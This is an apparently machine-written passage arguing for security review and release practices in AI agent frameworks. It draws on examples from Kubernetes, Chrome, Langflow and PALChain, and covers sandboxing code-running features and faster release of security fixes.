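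Kubernetes and Chrome are also well established, and many of their users would find it hard to leave. Developers starting a new agent can choose among several frameworks, so the experience of Kubernetes and Chrome is weak evidence about whether a framework with careful release and review processes would lose users. The Cyber Resilience Act may help by imposing the same duties on companies that compete to sell products in the EU.

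Adding protections later causes its own problems. When Langflow finally changed its default, some existing users could not sign in. Chromium warns that addressing security concerns in a finished feature normally requires costly redesign.

The Kubernetes project considers it appropriate to delay a feature if the developers need to improve it, but "harmful" if they are only waiting for an available reviewer. A small agent framework could reduce waits for reviewers by reviewing only features that will be on by default, or that let an agent run code, store information or exchange messages. One person who did not write the feature could review the developers' answers to a short questionnaire.

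Shipping everything else as experimental would not remove the risk, as with PALChain. An optional feature that runs code still needs a sandbox.

Security fixes need a faster release process than new features. Attackers began exploiting Langflow's public flows weeks before operators had a finished fix. Google sends fixes for serious flaws straight to the version of Chrome most people use. It releases security updates every week and is testing twice-weekly releases.
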